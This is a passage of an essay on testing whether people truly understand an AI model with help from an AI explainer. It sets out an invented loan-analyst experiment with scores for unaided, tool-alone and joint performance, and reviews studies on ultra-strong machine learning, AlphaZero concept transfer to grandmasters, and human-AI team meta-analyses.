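$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|.$$

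In an experiment on blood alcohol levels by Warren and colleagues, people who had learned from one kind of explanation later got 63.6 per cent of new cases right, against 61.4 per cent for another kind. A simulator could overestimate both scores by 20 points and still rank them correctly, but it could rank them wrongly if its two errors differed by more than 2.2 points. A simulator might also have memorised the standard formula for blood alcohol, so Kenny and colleagues replaced the data with invented data with meaningless labels.

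Kenny and colleagues compared 14 language models with the participants in five published studies. In the study of healthcare professionals, 12 of the 14 models tended to rank the three dashboards as people had, but the agreement was clearly better than none for only five. A random ranking of three dashboards would correlate positively with the human one half the time. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulators to supplement tests on people, not to replace them. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) similarly uses simpler programs to identify promising explanations, and checks the results against tests on people.

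### Improving a model and learning from it

Kim and colleagues also see language models as a quick, cheap stand-in for people when developing explainers that teach, but they aim to teach real people. They distinguish two cases by what the person wants.

In the *improve* case, the person wants to change what the model does. Let $M$ be the original model, $M'$ the changed one, and $f$ a measure of how good an output is for an input $x$. The person succeeds if $f(x, M'(x))$ is higher on average than $f(x, M(x))$. The analyst might want the network to stop penalising people who have just moved, and $f$ could measure how often it treats them like other applicants with the same debts. There should also be a limit on how much else may change, because otherwise she could succeed by replacing the network with a better one.

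In the *learn* case, the person wants to learn one of the machine's concepts, and has to predict whether the machine would apply it to new examples. If the concept were "flitting", the explainer's invented word for the mixture that the network tracks, the analyst would have to say which new applicants flit. Sometimes nobody can look up the right answers, as with a chess idea that no human player has mastered. Kim and colleagues would then measure a practical result, such as whether the player's rating goes up.

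Kenny and colleagues use similar categories, with notation that shows what each test scores. For model improvement, they score $AI^+$, the model after someone has used the explanation to change it. For learning, they score $H^+$, the human after she has learned from the explanation. They also have a measure for $HAI^+$, a human and a model doing a task together, such as a driver supervising a self-driving car. For the lender, that pair would be the analyst and the loan network deciding on applications together, not the analyst and the explainer.

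In Kenny and colleagues' learning test, the person must work independently when she applies what she has learned, so the analyst must end her conversation with the explainer before the quiz begins. If she can still ask the explainer which applicants flit during the quiz, a perfect score may show only that the explainer can recognise them.

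## What experiment separates joint understanding from unaided understanding?

A quiz after the conversation measures what the analyst can do alone. It doesn't show how much the explainer contributed to that, because she might have learned just as much by studying the old decisions for an afternoon, or what the two could have done together. To separate these, an experiment needs several scores and a second group of people.

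The second group comes from three criteria for machine learning that Donald Michie proposed in 1988, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) describe in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach people what it has learned, and they must then outperform people who studied only the data.

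This last comparison is demanding. A session with an explainer that raises an analyst's score from 50 marks to 58 looks much less useful if her colleagues reach 56 by reading old decisions for the same length of time.

### Turning the criterion into a measurement

Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to test a program against Michie's ultra-strong criterion. They think the main obstacle was the lack of a way to measure how well people comprehend a set of rules. Their method resembles a school reading test, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it. They define the comprehensibility of a set of rules as the average accuracy with which people classify new examples after studying the rules briefly and "without further sight" of them. To apply the criterion, they compare people who studied some examples with people who studied the rules a machine learned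 from those examples.

In one experiment, 43 students learned about an invented chemistry in which the rule for "exothermic" had the same structure as the definition of a grandparent. The researchers asked 22 of them to work out the rule from examples. Only 13 tried, and one succeeded. The other 21 in this group answered an average of 1.76 out of 7 questions correctly, and 5.24 after seeing the machine's rules. Practice could explain part of that rise, since they had just taken a similar test. The remaining students, who took no first test, averaged 4.33 after seeing the rules, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about 2.6 questions. Including the student who found the rule and got full marks lowers the estimate to about 2.3.

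It isn't clear whether students made this gain unaided. In another experiment in the same paper, the rules appeared again beside the questions, despite the definition. Muggleton and colleagues don't say whether this also happened in the chemistry experiment. If it did, the score of 4.33 measures how well students could apply an explanation in front of them rather than what they had learned from it.

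Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the comparison into a subtraction. Two groups take the same kind of test before and after a training session, but only one group sees explanations during the session. The explanatory effect is

$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C,$$

where $C_{ex}$ is the later accuracy of the group that saw explanations and $C$ is that of the group that studied examples on its own. An explanation is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative.

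Explanations can make people worse at a task. Ai and colleagues tested people on noughts and crosses, disguised because anyone who recognised the game would have had little room to improve. The explanations helped with positions that a player could win in two moves, but made people worse at those that took three. To account for this, Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation does harm if it is too complex for people to take in, and can't help if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem without it. An analyst who half remembers a long rule may therefore do worse than a colleague who relies on rough guesses, even if she did very well while the explainer applied the rule for her.

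*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) extends this work to the order in which people learn concepts. Its hypothesis is that a good order leaves learners with fewer possible rules to consider.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent version of the definition. It requires two separate, randomly chosen groups, and neither may look back at its study material during the test. It also allows explanations in any form and scores other than accuracy.

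These studies taught people to do a task, such as winning a game, whereas the analyst wants to learn about a network. The 2025 definition can also cover her case, because it starts from examples of a function's inputs and outputs. The function can be the loan network, and the examples can be the archive of old decisions.

Both groups in Michie's comparison answer alone, so it can detect unaided understanding but not joint understanding. Salomon, in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, distinguishes effects *with* a computer, which are improvements in performance during the partnership, from effects *of* a computer, which are the "cognitive residues" that last after it. Salomon (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, adds that people gain most when they are consciously engaged in the partnership, which suggests that an analyst who just copies out answers will gain less. An experiment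 on joint understanding has to measure both kinds of effect, as well as what the explainer can do by itself.

### Five scores

Suppose the lender has 100 trainee analysts and assigns half of them at random to work with the explainer. It then measures five scores out of 100:

- $H_0$, the trainees' score before they meet the explainer;
- $T$, the explainer's score alone;
- $HT$, the trainees' score while they can use the explainer;
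- $H_1$, their score afterwards, without the explainer or anything it wrote;
- $C_1$, the score of the other trainees, who spent the same time with the raw data.

None of the questions must have been used as examples. The sets of questions should be equally hard, or the lender should rotate them between trainees so that an easy set doesn't favour one score. Each question should have many possible answers, such as one that asks for the level of debt at which the network would change its verdict. If people only chose between "accept" and "reject", guessing alone could earn them 50 marks.

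To measure $T$, a program passes each question to the explainer word for word and records the reply. If a person rephrased the questions, the score would partly reflect that person's work. The explainer also mustn't run the loan network on the test questions, since it could then get full marks by reporting the network's answers.

The control group needs the same archive as the other trainees. If those trainees can test made-up applications on the network during their session, the control group must be able to as well. Otherwise the benefit of experimenting would look like a benefit of explanation. The lender could add a third group that studies explanations by a human expert, as Ai and colleagues did in 2025. That would show whether an AI explainer does better than a good written explanation.

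Conversations add another difficulty because each trainee will have a different one. Kim and colleagues expect large differences even among experts who trained together and work on the same project, since people prefer to learn in different ways. The experiment can still measure the average effect of having the explainer, but it can't show which replies produced the gain. Kim and colleagues also suggest that the explainer write a summary at the end of a conversation, like meeting notes. Trainees may study this summary during the session but must hand it in before the test for $H_1$.

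If the two groups start with equal scores, the lender can calculate three quantities:

$$\text{transfer gain} = H_1 - C_1$$

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{H_1 - C_1}{HT - C_1}$$

$$\text{joint gain} = HT - \max(H_0, T)$$

The transfer gain is how much people's unaided performance improves because of their earlier work with the explainer. Subtracting $C_1$ instead of $H_0$ removes what people would have learned from the data anyway. If the groups start with different scores, the lender should compare how much each group improved. The share retained is the part of the explainer's benefit that remains when the explainer is gone. The joint gain is how far people with the explainer outperform whichever does better alone, the people or the explainer.

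### Three invented cases

These invented cases all have $H_0 = 50$, $C_1 = 56$ and $HT = 86$, so the trainees who use the explainer look equally successful while they have it.

| Case | $T$ | $H_1$ | Joint gain | Transfer gain | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 84 | 58 | 2 | 2 | 7% |
| (b) | 70 | 58 | 16 | 2 | 7% |
| (c) | 84 | 80 | 2 | 24 | 80% |

In case (a), the explainer accounts for nearly all of the joint score. It scores 84 by itself, the trainees add 2 points, and afterwards they are only 2 points ahead of colleagues who never used it. Using a tool could also leave people worse off. In *The Extracted Mind*, Loock proposes that skills can move out of a person and into a tool, as an alternative to the views that the mind extends into tools or stays inside the person. The trainees in case (a) end up slightly better than they began, so they haven't lost any skill, but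 an $H_1$ of 45 would be a warning sign of skill loss.

In case (b), the trainees and the explainer together do much better than either alone, but almost none of the benefit transfers. A pair that understands something its human member doesn't should produce this pattern. In case (c), 24 points transfer, which is 80 per cent of the benefit. The trainees have learned most of what the explainer could show them, although they add very little to its score when they work with it.

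Cases (a) and (b) differ only in $T$, and cases (a) and (c) only in $H_1$. Researchers who measured $HT$ but not $T$ or $H_1$ would see the same rise from 50 to 86 in all three cases.

A difference of 2 points could easily be luck. If one trainee with a true accuracy of 58 per cent and another with 56 per cent each answered 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be

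$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{100} + \frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{100}} = 0.07,$$

or 7 points. With 50 trainees in each group it falls to about 1 point, or somewhat more because trainees differ in ability. So the experiment says little about any one analyst. The lender can learn that the explainer taught people like her, but it can't run her afternoon again without the explainer.

The joint gain can also mislead when the person is better than the tool. Suppose $H_0 = 50$, $T = 40$, $HT = 76$ and $H_1 = 75$. The joint gain is 26 points, but people score almost as well alone afterwards, so most of the gain comes from what they learned while working with the tool. Replacing $H_0$ with $H_1$ in the formula reduces the joint gain to 1 point. In case (b), this replacement makes no difference, because the explainer's score of 70 is still the higher one.

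### Where the extra points come from

The 16 extra points in case (b) don't have to come from joint understanding. The trainees get 50 questions right alone and the explainer gets 70. If their mistakes are unrelated, the trainees will correctly answer about 15 of the 30 questions that the explainer gets wrong. Someone who always picked the better answer would score about 85. Picking well might be easy if the trainees and the explainer knew about different subjects. The pair would then score about 85 just by combining what its members already knew.

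It therefore helps to count the questions that the pair gets right and both members get wrong alone. But even these may result from averaged errors. Suppose the network's limit for recent movers is 25 per cent, and a trainee guesses 21 and the explainer 29. Both are wrong, but their average is exactly right. In general, if two estimates have unrelated errors of the same typical size $\sigma$, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the typical error of their average is

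$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71\,\sigma.$$

No understanding has to pass between the two for this to happen.

To check for this, the lender can collect answers from the trainees and the explainer separately and combine them with a simple program. The program averages numerical answers and, for other questions, picks the more confident answer. The trainees should already have worked with the explainer, so that their answers reflect whatever they learned. If the program scores 83 in case (b), at most 3 of the 16 extra points come from working together on the questions. If it scores 71, the pair is doing something that this program can't reproduce.

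### Later tests and unfamiliar questions

A trainee who takes the test for $H_1$ five minutes after the session may simply remember the explainer's wording. A test a month later would show whether she has learned anything lasting. The control group must take it too, because they will also have forgotten things. If the scores in case (c) fell to 65 for the trainees who used the explainer and 54 for the others, the transfer gain would have dropped from 24 points to 11. Each test should have new questions, and ideally different trainees should take the early and late tests, because taking a test is also practice.

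Someone who has memorised the two debt limits can do well as long as the questions only require applying them. The 2025 study by Ai and colleagues included a harder test. People learned to locate a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the check that would rule out the most possibilities. They then had to choose the best check for finding a blockage in water pipes, and the best first step in searching an ordered list. The same strategy works in all three settings, but someone who had learned only facts about circuits would not know what to do in the other two.

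The lender could similarly train people to predict the network's decisions and then ask them what an applicant should change to get accepted. It could also retrain the network so that one limit moved, show everyone ten of the new decisions, and see who works out what changed. A trainee who fails may still understand when the original network rejects people. The lender can use unfamiliar questions to find out how far her understanding extends, and shouldn't claim that it extends any further.

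### Swapping the partners

Instead of removing the explainer, the lender can replace it with a different one that scores equally well alone. A trainee who has learned about the network should score about the same with the new explainer. Her score will fall if her success depended on the old explainer's habits or stored notes.

The opposite swap pairs the old explainer with a new trainee. Together, the two swaps are probably the best test of whether anything belongs to a particular pair. In another invented case, an analyst has worked with one explainer for a year and both explainers score 70 alone:

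| | Old explainer, with its notes | New explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced analyst | 86 | 73 |
| New analyst | 74 | 71 |

Compared with the two newcomers, an experienced analyst adds 2 points and an old explainer adds 3. If these gains simply added up, the original pair would score 76. It scores 86, so 10 points appear only when those two work together.

That result is expected if their knowledge of the network is spread across both of them, but it could also occur because the analyst has learned how to phrase questions for this explainer. To tell the difference, the lender would have to look at which questions the swaps affect. Trouble with routine questions would point to unfamiliarity with the tool, while trouble with questions that require combining old findings would point to shared knowledge.

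### Planted errors

The lender can also change some of the explainer's replies and see whether people notice. Suppose it gives an analyst 100 replies and makes 20 of them false. If she rejects 15 of the false replies and 8 of the 80 true ones, she catches 75 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the true replies. Both figures matter, because someone who rejected every reply would catch every error.

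The explainer's own mistakes are also informative. In case (a), it gets 16 questions wrong by itself and the trainees using it still get 14 wrong, so on balance they corrected very little. Planting errors has the advantage of letting the tester choose what kind of knowledge is needed to catch them.

Anyone in lending might doubt the claim that the network rejects people for having no debts, so an analyst can catch it without knowing anything about this network. A better false claim is that the network will accept an applicant who has debts at 30 per cent and moved house eleven months ago. It sounds reasonable, and she can reject it only if she sees that it conflicts with the 25 per cent limit. A false claim about something new, such as the effect of changing jobs, tests whether she checks what she is told, because understanding the two limits won't reveal the error but trying some applications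 on the network can.

Planted errors could teach people false rules and lower $H_1$, so this test should come last or use separate trainees. To correct any false rules, the lender should tell everyone afterwards which replies were false. Warning people beforehand would make them more suspicious than they are at work. The lender should check people's final answers as well as what they report. Clark's example of Temp2, who learns to disregard bad readings without realising it, suggests that some people may avoid an error without being able to point it out.

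An analyst who meets the glue-and-trust condition of automatic endorsement will accept every planted error. That result would be the strongest evidence both that the explainer is part of her mind and that she does not understand the network.

### Does removing the explainer change the subject?

A defender of extended understanding can object that $HT$ and $H_1$ measure different things. If the explainer is part of what realises the analyst's understanding, removing it before the test is like taking away Barbara's page or putting part of someone's brain to sleep. A low score afterwards would show that the removal did damage. The analyst could still have understood the network while she had the explainer, so a failure to transfer doesn't refute the view.

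The objection is correct, but it doesn't support the view that the person and the explainer understand the model jointly, because people who think the explainer is only a very useful tool also expect the score to fall when it is removed.

The explainer's own score is more informative here. If Barbara took the test, $T$ would be zero, because a sheet of paper can't answer a question about Dutch roll. She scores badly without the sheet and well with it, but she does all the connecting herself. In case (a), the explainer scores 84 alone, so it is hard to argue that it only gives the trainees a place to do the connecting. The argument from Barbara therefore has little force in case (a) and more in case (b).

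Baumgartner and Wilutzky argue in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* that even a cleverer experiment could not settle whether the explainer is part of the analyst's thinking. They discuss an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. People kept glancing back at the pattern instead of memorising it, and did worse when they had to keep their eyes still. Some philosophers conclude that the eye movements are part of the thinking, because changing either one changes the other.

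Baumgartner and Wilutzky reply that nobody can change a whole mental process without also changing some of its parts. Any manipulation of the whole therefore acts on two things at once, so seeing both change doesn't show whether one is part of the other. They argue that any results that fit a model in which the eye movements are part of the thinking also fit one in which the two merely have the same causes. An experiment can at most refute a particular claim, for example by showing that the two can vary independently. Otherwise, the choice between the models depends on things like explanatory power and simplicity, and Baumgartner and Wilutzky expect the two sides to disagree about how much weight each deserves.

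Their argument assumes that mental processes are not identical to the physical processes that realise them, which some philosophers reject. But the point about removal doesn't depend on that assumption. The drop from $HT$ to $H_1$ shows that performance depended on the explainer, which both sides already accept. A refutation is possible in case (c), where people do nearly as well without the explainer, because most of their understanding no longer depends on it, whatever was true during the session.

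### What would count for each view

| View | Results in its favour | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst understands unaided | High $H_1$ that lasts and covers unfamiliar questions | Low $H_1$ |
| Her understanding extends into the explainer | Low $T$ and high $HT$ after long, regular use, with the analyst doing much of the connecting | $T$ or $H_1$ almost as high as $HT$ |
| The pair understands as one unit | $HT$ well above $T$, $H_1$ and the combining program's score; a loss after either swap | Any of those three scores as high as $HT$ |
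| Nobody understands | Success only on familiar questions; missed contradictions | Success on unfamiliar questions and after retraining |

On the first view, the score that matters is $H_1$, not the transfer gain. If the analyst and her colleagues in the control group all score 90, she understands the network, but the explainer did not improve her understanding.

A low $H_1$ counts against the first view but doesn't bear on the second or third. Those two are hard to tell apart, since both are consistent with a pair that does well together and badly apart. The swaps help a little, because if the experienced analyst does just as well with any good explainer, there is less reason to think that the understanding belongs to one particular pair. A defender of extended understanding could accept that result, since Barbara can use any sheet of paper.

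The embedded view has no separate row because it predicts the same scores as the extended view. Defenders of the embedded view would attribute a high $HT$ to the analyst's skill in using a tool. Anyone who believes understanding requires conscious experience could accept a perfect score on every test and still deny that the pair understands anything.

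## What have experiments found with the explainer present and after it is removed?

Real experiments have each measured only some of the lender's five scores. Most were about a subject, such as logic or calculus, rather than a neural network. In one exception, researchers took knowledge from inside a network and tried to teach it to some of the world's best chess players.

### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

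DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores how the game might continue. The search settles on one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues represented an idea, or concept, as a vector $v$ in the network's activations. They compared the activations $z_t^{+}$ at each move $t$ of the chosen line with the activations $z_t^{-}$ of a worse line, and looked for a vector with

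$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every move. The chosen line then contains more of the concept than the rejected one. (AlphaZero may also choose a line to avoid something, in which case the inequality is reversed.) They preferred vectors that used as few of the network's neurons as possible, because a concept should contain nothing irrelevant. They took their positions from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Such positions were more likely to involve something the program had learned late.

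This produced many vectors, most of them no use for teaching. To filter them, the researchers used as a pupil an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained the pupil on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A comparison pupil trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games learned the concept more slowly. This filtering removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

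A second filter checked whether a concept was new to people. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 per cent of the original set passed both filters.

### Four grandmasters

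The pupils in the final test were four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, in three phases:

1. They chose a move in each of 12 or 16 positions, four for each concept.
2. They saw the same positions again, with the lines of play that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. They chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts, without AlphaZero's analysis.

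Nobody described the concepts to the grandmasters or told them which positions belonged together. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. With the pawn moved, White could later give up the queen and still stand better. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first phase and two out of four in the last.

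| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four (calculated) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues), gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44 per cent, which fits 7 out of 16. The 2025 article gives it as 7 out of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 points, which also fits a total of 16. The pooled score rises from 25 per cent to 46 or 47 per cent, depending on which total is used.

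If each puzzle counts as a separate trial, the pooled gain of 22 percentage points has a standard error of about 9, so it probably isn't just luck. But the first grandmaster accounts for 5 of the 11 extra solutions. The other three together went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to solving 19 of 39. That gain of 16 points has a standard error of 11, so it could be due to luck.

Schut and colleagues also report results by concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, and whole-number changes with these counts and this average must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore fewer than three standard errors above zero, not the seven that the reported figure implies.

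### What did the grandmasters learn?

The study has no control group, so nobody knows how the grandmasters would have done in the last phase if they had spent the same time on the positions without AlphaZero's lines. They might also have learned to distrust natural moves in general, after seeing a dozen positions in which the natural move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the gain, though they point out that players at this level look for unusual moves anyway.

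The grandmasters had no control group. One could have studied AlphaZero's lines in surprising positions that had no concept in common. The experiment with student networks used random positions from AlphaZero's games as a similar control. With so few players at grandmaster level, a control group would have been hard to find, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

A move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues note in the preprint that grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move, chose a different one and were marked wrong. Since a position may have more than one good move, this scoring is a harsh test of chess skill. It is appropriate for testing whether someone can predict AlphaZero, but the grandmasters were trying to find the best move and might have matched AlphaZero more often if they had been trying to predict it.

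AlphaZero's moves were the answer key, so AlphaZero alone would have scored 100 per cent, as would a grandmaster who could consult it. The study therefore couldn't have detected joint understanding, but it is evidence about unaided understanding. The grandmasters learned from examples, as the loan analyst might learn to recognise applicants who "flit", and the researchers found it hard to say what the positions for one concept had in common. If the gain is real, the grandmasters partly learned to use ideas that nobody has managed to put into words.

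### Explanations that machines rate highly

An explainer that writes in English should have an advantage over one that lists chess moves. Ai, Langer and colleagues tested AI-written explanations in a 2025 experiment on ultra-strong machine learning. People learned to find faults in electrical circuits, then faced similar problems with water pipes and ordered lists.

To produce the explanations, one program first used example circuits to learn logical rules for choosing a good check. Language models specialised for code then translated the rules into plain English, and a more general model combined the translations into one explanation. Three language models scored the explanations, including two that had helped write them. The researchers then read the top-scoring quarter and chose explanations that were technically correct.

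Of 150 people recruited online, six were excluded because they took unusually long. Of the 144 who remained, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also had the AI-written explanations, and 42 had short explanations written by experts. Everyone saw feedback on their answers while learning, then answered 15 test questions, five for each type of problem.

The score for each answer depended on how much the chosen check would narrow the search. Suppose any one of eight gates might be faulty. A check that splits them into two groups of four gives one bit of information, the most a two-outcome check can give. A check that separates one gate from the other seven gives only about 0.54 bits. The researchers adjusted the scores so that the best available check always earned 1 and a useless one earned 0.

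The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three types of problem, so there was no detectable transfer gain from the AI-written explanations, even on circuits, where people had practised.

The short expert explanations seemed to help some people. Among the 56 who had done better on their first question, those with expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than either other group. This is weak evidence, because the researchers looked at subgroups only after finding no overall effect, and a single question is a poor measure of ability. They call the finding exploratory.

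The language models that scored the explanations were wrong to prefer the AI-written ones to the kind of handwritten templates that had taught people successfully in earlier experiments. People learned nothing extra from the AI-written explanations, which were longer and more detailed. The scoring instructions rewarded depth and detail without penalising length. Poché and colleagues found a related problem with automated simulators, which can do well without making much use of an explanation.

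The writers included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A newer model might write something as short and clear as what the experts wrote, but a lender would have to test it on people to find out.

### Short rules and good lessons

The length of an explanation also mattered in earlier experiments of this type. In the 2020 study of disguised noughts and crosses, Ai and colleagues mainly compared 29 people who had explanations with 29 who did not. The explanations helped people with two-move wins but made them worse at three-move wins. They made no difference to one-move wins, presumably because those were already easy.

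The full rule for winning in three moves had seven parts. When the researchers asked people to describe their strategies, nobody in any group described this rule well, and most people mentioned only a small part of it. Those who had read the explanation seem to have been left with fragments of a rule they couldn't apply.

Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. The adults already played too well to improve much, and the explanations seemed to overwhelm the schoolchildren. The comparison of 58 people left out anyone whose first score was unusually high or low, so the results may not apply to complete beginners or experts.

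A long rule can be taught in parts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* describes experiments in which novices learned merge sort, which orders a list by sorting small parts and then combining them. People did better when the concepts came in order of increasing complexity, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. Participants who also saw machine-learned explanations adapted their strategies in ways that worked better.

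All these experiments tested whether people could win a game, sort a list or find a fault. Although the rules came from a machine, participants never had to predict what an opaque network would do.

### Practising with an AI and taking the test alone

An AI can also help someone learn without explaining anything at first. In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had learners write the explanations and a language model criticise them.

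The 92 participants, recruited online in the United States, practised introductory calculus for an hour. After each problem, 28 of them wrote an explanation of the answer and revised it in response to the model's feedback. If they failed twice, the model showed them a correct explanation. Another 35 chose an explanation from a list, and the other 29 went straight to the next problem. Everyone then took a test with no help.

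| Group | Problems completed in practice | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 58.9 | 75.2% | 84.6% |
| Chose explanations from a list | 43.8 | 75.4% | 81.3% |
| Wrote explanations with AI feedback | 16.9 | 76.0% | 85.2% |

On ordinary questions, the group with AI feedback scored 0.6 points higher than the group that only solved problems, so there was almost no transfer gain. But the feedback group had completed less than a third as many problems in the same hour.

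The two groups differed on questions that didn't contain enough information to be answered. For example, a question might ask whether a function had a slope at some point but leave out a fact needed to decide. The AI-feedback group's written explanations of these questions scored 11.9 points higher than the control group's. The AI-feedback group was also 9.3 points more likely to choose "not enough information", but that difference could be due to chance.

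A weakness of the result for written explanations is that GPT-5.1 marked them on the same four-level scale used for feedback during practice. The AI-feedback group had therefore spent an hour learning what earns high marks, while the control group wrote no explanations during practice and got no feedback on those it wrote in the first test. GPT-5.1's marks agreed fairly well with those of human graders, so the explanations it marked higher probably were better. The experiment also doesn't show whether the benefit came from writing, from the feedback or from reading the correct explanations.

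The questions with missing information are the most relevant to the loan analyst, who has to notice when the explainer's account doesn't settle a case, for instance because it never mentions job changes. Writing her own account and having the explainer criticise it might help her notice such gaps more than reading a finished account would. But the participants were studying calculus, where the model giving the feedback could reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and an explainer that invents details about a network would give worse feedback.

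### Pairs usually trail their better member

The joint gain compares a pair with whichever member does better alone, and two large reviews have collected such comparisons.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pairs did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pairs tended to fall short of that standard when making decisions and to exceed it when creating content.

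Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, pairs of a person and an AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of the two working alone. The 2024 figures were 0.64 higher and 0.23 lower, so the newer, more capable systems had not closed the second gap.

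The average joint gain in these experiments is therefore negative, which is a reason not to assume that a person and an AI who do well together must be achieving something jointly. But results varied widely between experiments, so the average doesn't rule out joint understanding. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which is similar to the analyst knowing about the clerks while the explainer knows about the network.

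Margondai and colleagues point out that in the 2024 review, human-AI pairs beat their better member by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. An analyst facing a network she can't read is almost always the weaker member of the pair.

### Explanations work better with feedback

In the 2024 review, explanations didn't help human–AI pairs outperform the better of the two working alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They checked the review's 74 studies and found that a typical study had a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition.

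When people had explanations but no feedback, pairs scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better member. When they had both, pairs scored about 0.3 above it, although the uncertainty range includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One possible reason is that people who find out which answers were wrong can learn to recognize bad explanations, while those who don't can judge an explanation only by how persuasive it is.

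No study in the review randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. The learning is also mainly about when to trust the AI. Someone could become very good at this and still know nothing about the subject once the AI is gone.

### Logic questions and visual puzzles

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which explanations did help people beat the AI. Eighty people, split evenly into four groups, each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of those ten answers were right.

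| What people saw | Accepted correct AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and an AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Participants "recovered" when they rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. Only the group with AI-written explanations scored higher than the AI's 60 per cent, and even that group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

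If $T$ is the AI's accuracy, $a$ the share of its correct answers that people accept and $r$ the share of its wrong answers that they put right, the pair's score is

$$HT = Ta + (1-T)r.$$

When people saw only the answer, they lost about 2.3 of every ten questions by rejecting correct answers and gained 1.1 by correcting wrong ones. When they also saw the AI's explanations, they lost about 0.6 and gained 1.9.

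The formula also shows why a more accurate AI is harder to beat, since it gives people more correct answers to reject and fewer wrong ones to fix. If people kept accepting 89.2 per cent of correct answers and fixing 47.5 per cent of wrong ones, the pair would beat the AI only while the AI was right less than about 81 per cent of the time. Above that level, they would do better to accept every answer. However, people might become less ready to overrule an AI that was usually right.

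This may be the joint gain that supporters of a joint system are looking for, but the experiment can't establish that it is. No group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so people might have solved the recovered questions anyway. The explanations may also have helped by setting out an argument that people could check for themselves, in which case the understanding would belong to those people rather than to the joint system.

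Explanations didn't have this effect on visual puzzles, where people had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. People alone scored 24.6 per cent, the AI alone scored 60 per cent, and people with different kinds of AI help scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. People who read AI-written explanations recovered from only 16.2 per cent of the AI's mistakes, the lowest of any group, though the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. An explanation in words is probably harder to check against a picture than against an argument.

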